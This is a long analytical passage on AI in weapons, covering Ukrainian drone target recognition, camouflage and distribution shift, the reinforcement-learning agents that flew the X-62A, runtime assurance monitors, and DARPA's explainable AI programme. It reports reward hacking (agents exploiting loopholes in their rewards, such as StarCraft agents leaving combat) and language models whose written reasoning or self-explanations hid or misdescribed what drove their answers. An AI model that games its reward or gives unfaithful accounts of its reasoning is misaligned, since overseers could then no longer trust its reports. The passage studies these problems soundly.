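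Molfar and AIN also extend the lost-link argument to long-range drones that select their own targets. Far behind the front, an operator can attack a moving target only through satellites or a chain of radio relays. Without them, a long-range drone can hit only places whose coordinates are known in advance, unless it can select targets itself. Molfar and AIN add that even a 25 per cent error rate would not matter much to an attacker with enough cheap drones. This is plausible as a military calculation, but if 1,000 such drones attacked, 250 would hit something else and endanger the people nearby. The lost-link argument is also weaker for these drones, because no person has chosen the target before the link fails.

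### Hit rates and who reports them

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent with AI, according to the report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. CSIS later gave hit rates of 10 to 20 per cent without machine guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it.

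CSIS does not sell drones, but it got these hit rates from interviews rather than its own measurements. It spoke to Ukrainian officers and officials, who want more of the equipment, and to manufacturers, who sell it. CSIS also reported that one or two guided drones could replace eight or nine ordinary ones. That is consistent with the hit rates (at 12 per cent, a target takes about eight drones on average), but the claim probably comes from the same people and so adds little evidence.

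A hit rate also depends on whether it is measured per launch or per lock. If a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 of those hit, the success rate is 75 per cent of locks but only 30 per cent of launches. The difference matters because crews struggled to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target at all, according to a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War in 2025. The same manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, whereas CSIS had given an average range of one kilometre in combat. A drone pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press also found AI targeting unfinished and poor at following vehicles over rough ground.

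Guidance has probably improved since then, and Axe considers the jamming problem "largely solved" for Ukrainian drones. It seems safe to conclude that machine guidance raises hit rates considerably under jamming, but not to give a specific rate. A high hit rate also shows only that drones reach the targets they lock onto, not that a drone choosing its own target would choose the right one.

### When the scene changes

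Ukraine's defence ministry encountered distribution shift early in the war. In 2022 its Avengers team trained recognition models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, where Russian columns were passing. After the Russians withdrew from the north, the fighting moved to front lines and the footage came from drones. The same kinds of vehicles now appeared from above, at different sizes and resolutions, and CSIS reports that the old models became less useful.

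Smoke hides parts of a vehicle, so the network has fewer cues. Snow covers edges and changes the background, and camouflage nets and branches break up the outline. An inflatable tank supplies the cues that the network learned to associate with tanks, so its score may be high. The network can also identify the type of a captured vehicle correctly and still cause a wrongful attack, because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, and a picture of one may contain nothing that identifies its current crew.

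CSIS says that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both can be true at different times, depending on how recently engineers trained the network and the enemy changed its methods.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects object detection. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They tested it on seven of those types, using 190 pictures without camouflage and 303 with branches, netting or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector names vehicles correctly and draws boxes accurately around them.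 The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it, and was lowest with branches, at 54.1.

These pictures were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles mostly remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. A drone's camera adds distance, blur and a view from above, so the figures do not apply directly to combat, but the fall is large for such favourable pictures.

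In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose recognition model on 289 images of vehicles cut from three public videos of the war. They did not train the model further. It correctly classified 81 per cent of the images from the first video, 45 per cent from the second and 88 per cent from the third. Alblas and colleagues link the differences to video quality. A model trained for the purpose might do better, but someone who had tested this one only on the first and third videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the second.

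An opponent can also design a pattern to defeat a particular kind of detector. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes an experiment that placed digitally camouflaged vehicles in new backgrounds of the same general type. A common detector's score fell from 99.5 to 38.2 per cent. The experiment used edited images, and paint on a muddy vehicle may work less well.

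A single overall accuracy figure is a poor guide to how a drone's recogniser will perform. Suppose 80 per cent of the scenes it processes are familiar and it is right in 95 per cent of those, but in only half of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is then 86 per cent, far higher than its accuracy in unfamiliar scenes.

overall accuracy = (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.76 + 0.10 = 86 per cent

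The recogniser gets 14 of every 100 scenes wrong, and 10 of those errors fall in the 20 unfamiliar scenes. A commander who knows only the average will expect about one error in seven in all conditions, but the rate is one in twenty on an ordinary day and one in two after a snowfall. The enemy can also change the mix of scenes. If new camouflage makes 60 per cent of them unfamiliar, overall accuracy drops from 86 to 68 per cent with no change to the software.

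A drone cannot rely on its network's scores to detect unfamiliar scenes and hold fire in them, because the network can give a high score to an object unlike anything in training, such as the horsebox in the tank example. Distribution shift is therefore more dangerous in drones that choose targets than in drones with terminal guidance, where a pilot who looks at the picture before locking on provides a separate check, like the second operator in the Patriot example. The check is weaker if the pilot merely accepts a box that the software has drawn.

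### Retraining and retesting

Ukrainian developers reply that they can retrain their models quickly. They use small models that run on cheap chips, and they update them with pictures from the front. CSIS describes a related system, Zvook, which recognises aircraft by sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates every listening station remotely. The supply of training material is also growing. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. Russia may be collecting its own training material. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think that its recent daytime raids serve partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

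The camouflage experiment partly supports this reply. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training pictures and retrained the detector. Its score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44 per cent of the loss without any real pictures of camouflage. If retraining closed the same fraction of the gap in the example above, accuracy in unfamiliar scenes would rise from 50 to about 70 per cent, and overall accuracy from 86 to 90 per cent.

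But the new version's score on multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, because the editing model could not imitate that kind convincingly. There were only three training runs, so chance may explain part of the fall. Training on a few real examples helped the editing model and eventually raised the multi-spectral score to 79.8, but the overall score for camouflaged vehicles then dropped to 64.9. Retraining changes weights that the network uses for many kinds of picture, and nobody can tell from the weights what else has changed, so engineers have to test the network again.

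Testing delays updates to a drone's vision model, and the enemy can use that time. Suppose Russian units change their camouflage every six weeks, and Ukrainian engineers need one week to gather pictures and retrain the model and two weeks to test it. The new version is then up to date for three weeks out of six, or five if they skip the tests. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* similarly argues that models retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed them.

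A partial retest can be much faster. The Avengers team keeps a set of pictures that it never uses for training, including tanks in other colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Before the drones fly, engineers can test each new version on such a set and catch a drop in accuracy like the one seen with multi-spectral camouflage. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) recommends testing at many degrees of covering, since testing at one level reveals little about how a model gets worse as more of the vehicle is hidden. The number of trials needed for a full retest depends on the error rate an army will accept. No stored set can include a decoy that the enemy has not yet built, so for the first days after a change, crews fly without knowing how accurate their software is.

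## The X-62A and other fighter aircraft flown by AI

The networks in Ukrainian drones recognise a target and help steer the drone into it. The US military has trained networks to fly a fighter through an entire engagement against a manoeuvring opponent. Its main test aircraft for this work, the X-62A, is a modified two-seat F-16 that flies with simulated weapons and safety pilots on board. It is therefore not an autonomous weapon, though similar software could fly one.

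### The AlphaDogfight trials

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a simulated tournament to find out whether AI agents (programs that fly an aircraft by themselves) could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams entered agents in one-against-one dogfights, fought at close enough range for pilots to see each other. In August 2020 the winning agent, built by the contractor Heron Systems, beat an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft by five fights to nil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

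DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, said the results came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers", as Fortune (2020) reported. One was the gun, which worked like a laser beam. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's runner-up, give its exact rule in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose:

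damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

That comes to 0.8 units a second at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. Real shells scatter, run out and take time to reach the target. The simulator also gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of its opponent, which no real sensor can do.

### Reinforcement learning, step by step

The tank recogniser in the first section learned from labelled pictures. Nobody can label the correct stick movement for every moment of a dogfight, so Lockheed's engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores.

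Each step begins with the state, a list of numbers describing both aircraft. A neural network turns the state into an action, the settings for the throttle and the three sets of control surfaces. The simulator calculates how both aircraft move over the next fiftieth of a second. The training program then calculates a reward, a score for the resulting situation. In Lockheed's version, the agent gained points for keeping its nose pointed at the opponent within gun range, lost points when the opponent did the same to it, and lost up to four points for flying too near the ground.

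A good move may pay off only later, so a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will eventually follow from an action. After each step the program compares that estimate with a better-informed one:

new estimate = reward now + 0.99 × estimated value of the next state

Suppose the critic rates an action at 8, the action earns 2 points, and the critic rates the resulting state at 10. The new estimate is 2 + (0.99 × 10) = 11.9, so training adjusts the critic's weights to move its rating of the action towards 11.9. Training also makes the flying network more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A small bonus for variety keeps the network trying new actions.

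The factor of 0.99 applies at each of the 50 steps in a second. A point earned one second from now therefore counts for 61 per cent of a point earned immediately, and a point earned in ten seconds counts for less than 1 per cent. The designers' choice of factor limits how far into the future consequences affect the flying network's training.

Lockheed's agent had three flying networks with different rewards, plus a fourth network that chose among them ten times a second. They trained first against easy scripted opponents, and later against about 30 different ones and copies of the agent itself. One training run included tens of thousands of fights, and a flying network took up to a month to reach its best performance.

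### Tactics that the designers did not intend

Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. Heron's agent won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting, a difficult manoeuvre that pilots rarely use, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered a rival agent. American training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire. The agent did not have to follow those rules, which helped it win, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

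Pope and colleagues can explain why their own agent also attacked head-on. One of its three flying networks was rewarded for being behind the opponent. The other two were rewarded according to where the aircraft's nose was pointing, regardless of which way the opponent faced, so they learned to attack from every side. The weights of such networks are opaque, but people wrote the rewards and can read them. A careful reader could have predicted from the rewards that the agent would attack head-on, but not when it would do so.

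A reward can also favour reckless tactics. Suppose that shooting down the opponent earns 10 points, being shot down loses 10, and a draw earns nothing. A head-on pass that wins six times in ten and loses the other four is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. A cautious turn that wins once in ten and otherwise draws is worth 1 point, so training will favour the head-on pass. If the designers had set the penalty for being shot down at 30 points, the head-on pass would be worth 6 − 12 = −6 points, and training would favour the cautious turn.

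Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, rewarded for covering users, that hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents being trained to command troops in the video game StarCraft II. They learned to collect the reward by leaving the combat area, after which the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought for them.

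Designers could try to fix this by rewarding only the final result, but an untrained agent might fly for weeks without hitting anything, and would have nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues tried something close to this with one version of their choosing network, which they rewarded only for hits scored and avoided. Over 300 test fights, it won 91 more than it lost. The version they entered in the tournament, which they also rewarded for pointing at the opponent and staying off the ground, won 134 more than it lost. The extra rewards therefore seem to help, but each is the designers' guess about what good flying looks like and could contain a loophole.

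AI agents can develop tactics that are familiar to human pilots. In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, agents that shared a team reward developed cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training. A wingman who recognises a manoeuvre has some idea of what comes next, even if nobody can explain how the network chose it. These agents have so far flown only in simulation.

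### From the simulator to the X-62A

Before any agent had flown, Lockheed's engineers found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on a different type of graphics chip. Each difference altered the next input, fifty times a second, until the two fights looked quite different and some wins became losses. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently, and cut off the later decimal places to make the results match again. Even software with no deliberate randomness can therefore be hard to predict over a whole fight.

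Real flight adds wind, sensor noise, control delays and airflow that no model captures perfectly. The X-62A is well suited to finding differences between simulation and flight because its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents. The tests had no major problems but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

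The aircraft made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when it flew against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The agents first flew defensively, then attacked nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots could switch the AI off at any time, and Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights.

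Officials refused to say how often the AI won, according to Defense News (2024). The programme manager said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The published results support that claim but provide little evidence of how well the AI fights or how rare a dangerous error would be. The software kept changing, but even if a single version had flown all 21 flights and all had been dogfights, 21 flights without a dangerous error would only support an error rate below about one flight in seven.

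DARPA also measured how much pilots trusted the AI. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that recorded their physical reactions while an AI agent handled the dogfight and they managed the wider battle. These readings may show whether a pilot trusts the AI too little or too much, but only if someone already knows how much trust is justified. Similar readings from the Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have shown that they trusted their system, but not whether they were right to.

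### Runtime assurance

The X-62A's safety trip system let developers update an agent and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Nobody could have examined a new network thoroughly in that time. Such systems use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller before it breaks a safety limit.

The learned controller proposes a command, such as "roll left and pull", and the monitor checks whether it is safe. A backup controller can perform a simple manoeuvre that engineers understand well, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. A switching rule determines which controller flies the aircraft.

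The monitor needs the safety limit as a number. Let *x* be the state of the aircraft (its position, speed, attitude and so on) and let *h*(*x*) be a function that is zero or more whenever the aircraft is within the limit. For a minimum altitude, the function is simple:

*h*(*x*) = altitude − minimum altitude

The monitor predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup controller took over now, and finds the lowest value of *h* along that path. Checking only that *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 at this moment is not enough, because an aircraft diving steeply just above the floor can no longer avoid going through it. The learned controller keeps flying unless its next command would push the lowest predicted value below zero, in which case the backup controller takes over.

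Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second, and the floor is at 1,500 metres. It is losing 100 metres of height a second. The backup manoeuvre needs one second to take effect and then pulls up at 4 g. The height lost in the pull-up follows from the simplified equations of flight in Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, if the speed stays constant:

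height lost = (speed² ÷ *g*) × ln[(4 − cos 30°) ÷ (4 − 1)] = 4,077 × 0.0437 ≈ 178 metres

Including the first second, the aircraft needs 278 metres to recover. At 2,000 metres, *h* is 500 and the lowest value of *h* on the backup path is 500 − 278 = 222, so the learned controller may keep diving. About 2.2 seconds later, at 1,778 metres, that lowest value reaches zero, so the backup controller takes over and the aircraft levels out at 1,500 metres. If the monitor had waited until *h* itself reached zero, the aircraft would have sunk to 1,222 metres. In a 60-degree dive the aircraft would need about 800 metres to recover, so the monitor would have to step in much earlier.

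The aircraft starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre works, and the monitor accepts only commands that leave the aircraft in another such state. The backup manoeuvre therefore always remains available, whatever the network does. Engineers can prove this without knowing the network's weights.

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler version on the X-62A in September 2024. Their filter does not switch abruptly but blends the two commands, giving the backup more weight as the limit approaches:

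command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ is close to zero far from the limit and one at the limit. In 14 tests over five flights, the filter supervised a human pilot who tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and turned away from a boundary drawn on the map. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The filter also intervened rather early near the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

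An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), applied a similar filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but on a simulated X-62A. The mathematics is the same whether a person or a network proposes the commands, but a network may find unusual cases in the model that a test pilot would not. The flights with a human are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the filter would contain an AI.

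### Limits with a formula and targets without one

Many flight limits have a formula like the one for altitude. For separation, *h* is the distance to the other aircraft minus the smallest distance allowed. For a boundary on the map, *h* is the distance to it. To enforce several limits at once, the monitor uses the smallest of their values, because if that one is zero or more, so are the others.

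All of these guarantees depend on the sensors and the model. If a faulty altimeter gives a wrong *h*, the monitor will protect the wrong altitude. Separation also depends on what the other aircraft does. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation flight, assumed that the lead aircraft would manoeuvre reasonably and that there would be no adversary. In a dogfight, an enemy pilot may deliberately break both assumptions.

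Runtime assurance cannot guarantee that the aircraft has chosen the right target. Instruments can measure altitude, but not whether an aircraft is hostile. Engineers could write *h*(*x*) = tank score − 0.9 for the recogniser in the first section, and the monitor would block every attack with a score below 0.9. But the score comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check, so the monitor might still allow an attack on a horsebox. A second network could check the first, but it may make the same mistakes if it learned from similar pictures.

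A monitor can still limit the damage by blocking all attacks outside a set area or after a certain time, which reduces the number of wrong targets the weapon can attack. In 2003, such a rule might have protected an aircraft on a published approach route, if someone had programmed the route into the monitor. Inside the permitted area, the monitor would not help distinguish a Tornado from a missile.

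### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the network, typically that its output stays within certain limits for every input within certain ranges. For example, a single unit might calculate 2*a* − *b* and replace negative results with zero. If *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, its output cannot exceed 2, which covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. A proof program carries such bounds through the network layer by layer.

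The bounds usually become too loose to be useful, so the program divides the problem into cases according to which units output zero. Each of the networks Lockheed flew had 12,288 units in its hidden layer, which in theory gives 2^12,288 combinations. Most cannot occur, and good programs rule out many at once, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several claims about neural networks of 300 units each for a drone collision-avoidance system, and found a counterexample to another. One claim was that the network's score for "no conflict" would never exceed a set level when the intruding aircraft was distant and much slower. Later programs can check image networks with millions of weights, but usually for narrower claims, such as that changing every pixel very slightly will not change the answer.

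Proving how a network will behave in a dogfight is harder because its output changes its next input 50 times a second, so the proof must also cover the aircraft and the opponent. The research on the X-62A has avoided this by proving properties of the filter instead of the network. Proving that a network identifies targets correctly would first require a definition of a tank in terms of pixels, which nobody can write and faster proof programs would not supply.

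### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed what had not yet been tested on the X-62A: real-world sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The Air Force began testing with real-world sensors in April 2026. D'Urso (2026) reported in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The intercepts show that the software could reach an aircraft it sensed for itself, but the published accounts do not describe a test of whether it could tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one. A parallel programme tested another developer's agent and stricter safety rules meant to keep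 autonomous aircraft within limits set by users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

In Europe's best-known test, held in Sweden in May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab flew a Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing. The last flight was against another real Gripen. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire. The fights took place beyond visual range, where pilots track their opponents only through sensors and data links.

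American research is moving the same way. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, which lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. The agency plans to use a group of these jets to develop AI for combat beyond visual range between several aircraft on each side. Identification, which has no safety formula, matters more at such distances, while manoeuvring matters less.

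The Air Force also wants uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with its crewed fighters. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported that one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, had flown with F-35s by September 2026, but that the company was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reported that four of the aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluations so far in December. They carry no safety pilot to switch off the AI, so either someone has to do it over a radio link, which an enemy can jam, or the decision is left to the software.

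## DARPA's explainable AI programme and the demand for explainable weapons

Runtime assurance cannot check whether a learned system has chosen the right target, so researchers have tried to work out from the network itself why it made its choice. DARPA, which ran the dogfight trials, also ran a research programme on this problem called Explainable AI (XAI). According to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, the idea dates from 2015 and the research ran for four years from 2017.

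The programme was meant for people who depend on AI systems they did not build. Such a person might be an analyst whose software recommends a video of two lorries being loaded, or an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA wanted systems that could explain their rationale, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. The agency therefore expected explanations to make systems more predictable as well.

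Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. They started from an apparent trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The most accurate methods, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain, while simple decision trees were easy to follow but less accurate. Some teams changed the networks to learn features people could name, some used models that were readable from the start, and others studied an unmodified network from outside.

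### Heat maps, stand-in models and examples

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it affected the network's score. The simplest way to make one is to cover a small patch, run the network again, record how far the score falls, and repeat for every patch. Quicker methods use the network's weights to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

A heat map shows where the network found its evidence, but people still have to guess what the evidence was. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, published by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. One marked the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, and they looked remarkably similar. Covering one patch at a time can also miss a cue when another cue is enough on its own. If either the turret or the tracks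 is enough for a high score, covering one of them changes the score little, and the map marks both as unimportant.

Another method runs many altered versions of one picture through the network and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the network, but only for pictures close to the original. The best-known version is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016.

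Explanations can also consist of examples. A team at Rutgers University selected the training examples that best showed how a model made decisions, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University traced which training data most influenced an agent's behaviour. The contractor Raytheon BBN combined several methods. Its researchers matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels, so the system could describe an object as a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars". The system could also retrieve similar training cases and give reasons for rejecting other answers.

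A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "if the barrel had been hidden, the system would not have attacked".

### A tank, its barrel and some mud

Suppose engineers want to know why the recogniser in the first section gave its tank a share of 0.936, or 0.94 after rounding. They divide the picture into the vehicle's body, its gun barrel and the churned mud around it. They then make eight versions, covering every possible combination of these parts with plain grey, and run each version through the network. The tank's share comes out as follows:

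| Parts of the tank left visible | Mud visible | Mud covered |
|---|---|---|
| Body and barrel | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Body only | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Barrel only | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The average share is 0.75 with the mud visible and 0.26 with it covered, a difference of 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.34 for the body and 0.06 for the barrel. If each part counts as 1 when visible and 0 when covered, the best-fitting formula is:

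share of tank ≈ 0.06 + (0.34 × body) + (0.06 × barrel) + (0.49 × mud)

The formula gives 0.95 for the original picture, close to the network's 0.94. LIME works similarly, but it divides the picture into more patches, covers random selections of them, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original.

The mud adds more to the score than the tank does. Engineers who learn this can predict that the system will miss tanks on dry ground, because the score without mud is only 0.48 and an attack requires 0.9. They also have a reason to test the system on tractors in muddy fields.

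A counterfactual could have misled them. Covering the mud would have prevented the attack, but so would covering the barrel, which lowers the share to 0.88. An operator told only about the barrel might conclude that the system had recognised a gun.

The fitted formula has weaknesses too. The network never saw grey patches in training, so some of the fall in the score may come from the grey itself. The formula may also be wrong for a tank in snow or one seen from another angle. *Through a Glass, Darkly* cites scholars who think much of this research produces an "ersatz understanding" of the network.

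### Did explanations help people?

DARPA's teams planned to compare four conditions: an AI system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a standard system that could not explain its outputs. They would measure the quality of the explanations, users' satisfaction, how well users could understand and predict the system, how well they performed the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times.

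About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. The studies included many experiments on different tasks, so they do not yield one figure for how much explanations helped. Users preferred systems that gave explanations along with decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. In work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone did.

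In an experiment published in 2020, Andrew Anderson and colleagues on the programme's Oregon State University team found that understanding an AI agent better did not always help people predict its actions. They had 124 people without AI training watch a learned agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, another saw heat maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, and the last saw both heat maps and bars. Only the last group understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw no explanations. But in some situations it was worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action, and the explanations took its members a lot of mental effort.

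In a 2021 study outside the programme, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs. However, they did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

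In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased participants' trust even when the model was wrong, but were not enough to let them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

For weapons, this could be dangerous even if the total number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose a recogniser makes 100 recommendations to attack, of which 80 are right. An operator without explanations accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so 8 real targets escape and 10 wrongful attacks go ahead. With persuasive explanations, the operator accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, so 4 real targets escape and 14 wrongful attacks go ahead. There are 18 mistakes in both cases, but the explanations lead to 4 more wrongful attacks.

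Results are better when people use explanations to look for a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw explanations of the same outputs, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This was a small study of an obvious fault, but the fault closely resembles the problem with the mud. DARPA's programme managers likewise concluded that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong.

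### Whether an explanation matches the computation

An explanation can be convincing without describing what the network did. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, erasing what the networks had learned. Some popular heat-map methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture and could not have helped anyone discover what the network had learned.

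Large language models, which can explain their answers in fluent prose, raise the same problem. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. An operator who read the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

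Researchers can also study the computation directly. In 2025, another Anthropic team built a more readable substitute for parts of a language model, with units that often matched recognisable concepts. They traced how these units influenced one another, then suppressed or strengthened the corresponding activity in the original model to test their explanation.

In one case the researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it did this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers would not have discovered the difference by reading the model's answer.

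Reading a model's internals this way is more reliable than asking the model for an explanation, because researchers can check the result by intervening in the network. But the method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. It is also too slow for an operator who must decide in seconds, though it is useful to an engineer who has weeks to investigate.

### The legal case for explanation

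The programme gave some lawyers hope that opaque weapons could become easier to judge. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected operators to learn from simulations which cues a weapon relied on, and to become accountable for the tasks they then gave it. The article also suggests allowing a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. This safeguard has the same flaw as a runtime monitor that relies on the tank score, because the explanation depends on the network it is supposed to check.

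Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that existing law already requires some explanation. Their argument has three steps:

1. People who carry out an attack must be able to foresee what their weapon will do and whom it will harm.
2. If the weapon is completely opaque, they cannot foresee this well enough.
3. The use of completely opaque weapons may therefore be unlawful, even though no treaty mentions opacity.

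The first step has strong support, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution all depend on prediction. Kwik and Van Engers also find a duty of foresight in weapon reviews. In their view, a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave in a way nobody could foresee.

The second step is harder to defend. Kwik and Van Engers point out that nobody can test a learned system in every scenario. Even a well-briefed commander may struggle to judge how it will respond to more civilians in the area, or to an enemy trying to fool it. But people can also fail to predict weapons that they understand. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot shootdowns, in which the system's rules were readable but crews did not know about its weaknesses. They also cite the M-87 Orkan, a rocket that the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded as indiscriminate because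 its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The legal problem was that nobody could predict closely enough where the rocket would land, even though engineers understood how it worked.

Kwik and Van Engers limit their conclusion in ways that bring it closer to their critics' position. They accept that the law does not demand perfect accuracy, and that a commander in the field needs only a "reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work there. They want most of the explaining to happen during design and testing. Reviewers could then approve a weapon with written restrictions on where and how to use it.

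Their argument is stronger on responsibility after an unlawful attack. The International Criminal Court generally requires proof that defendants knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and the user of an opaque weapon can claim not to have known. Kwik and Van Engers compare this with an American case, *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader's algorithm placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court inferred his intent largely from testimony that he had asked for an algorithm that would do this. If he had asked only for profit and the algorithm had learned to place false orders by itself, his intent would have been very difficult to prove. Opacity could therefore protect users who prefer not to know how their weapons work.

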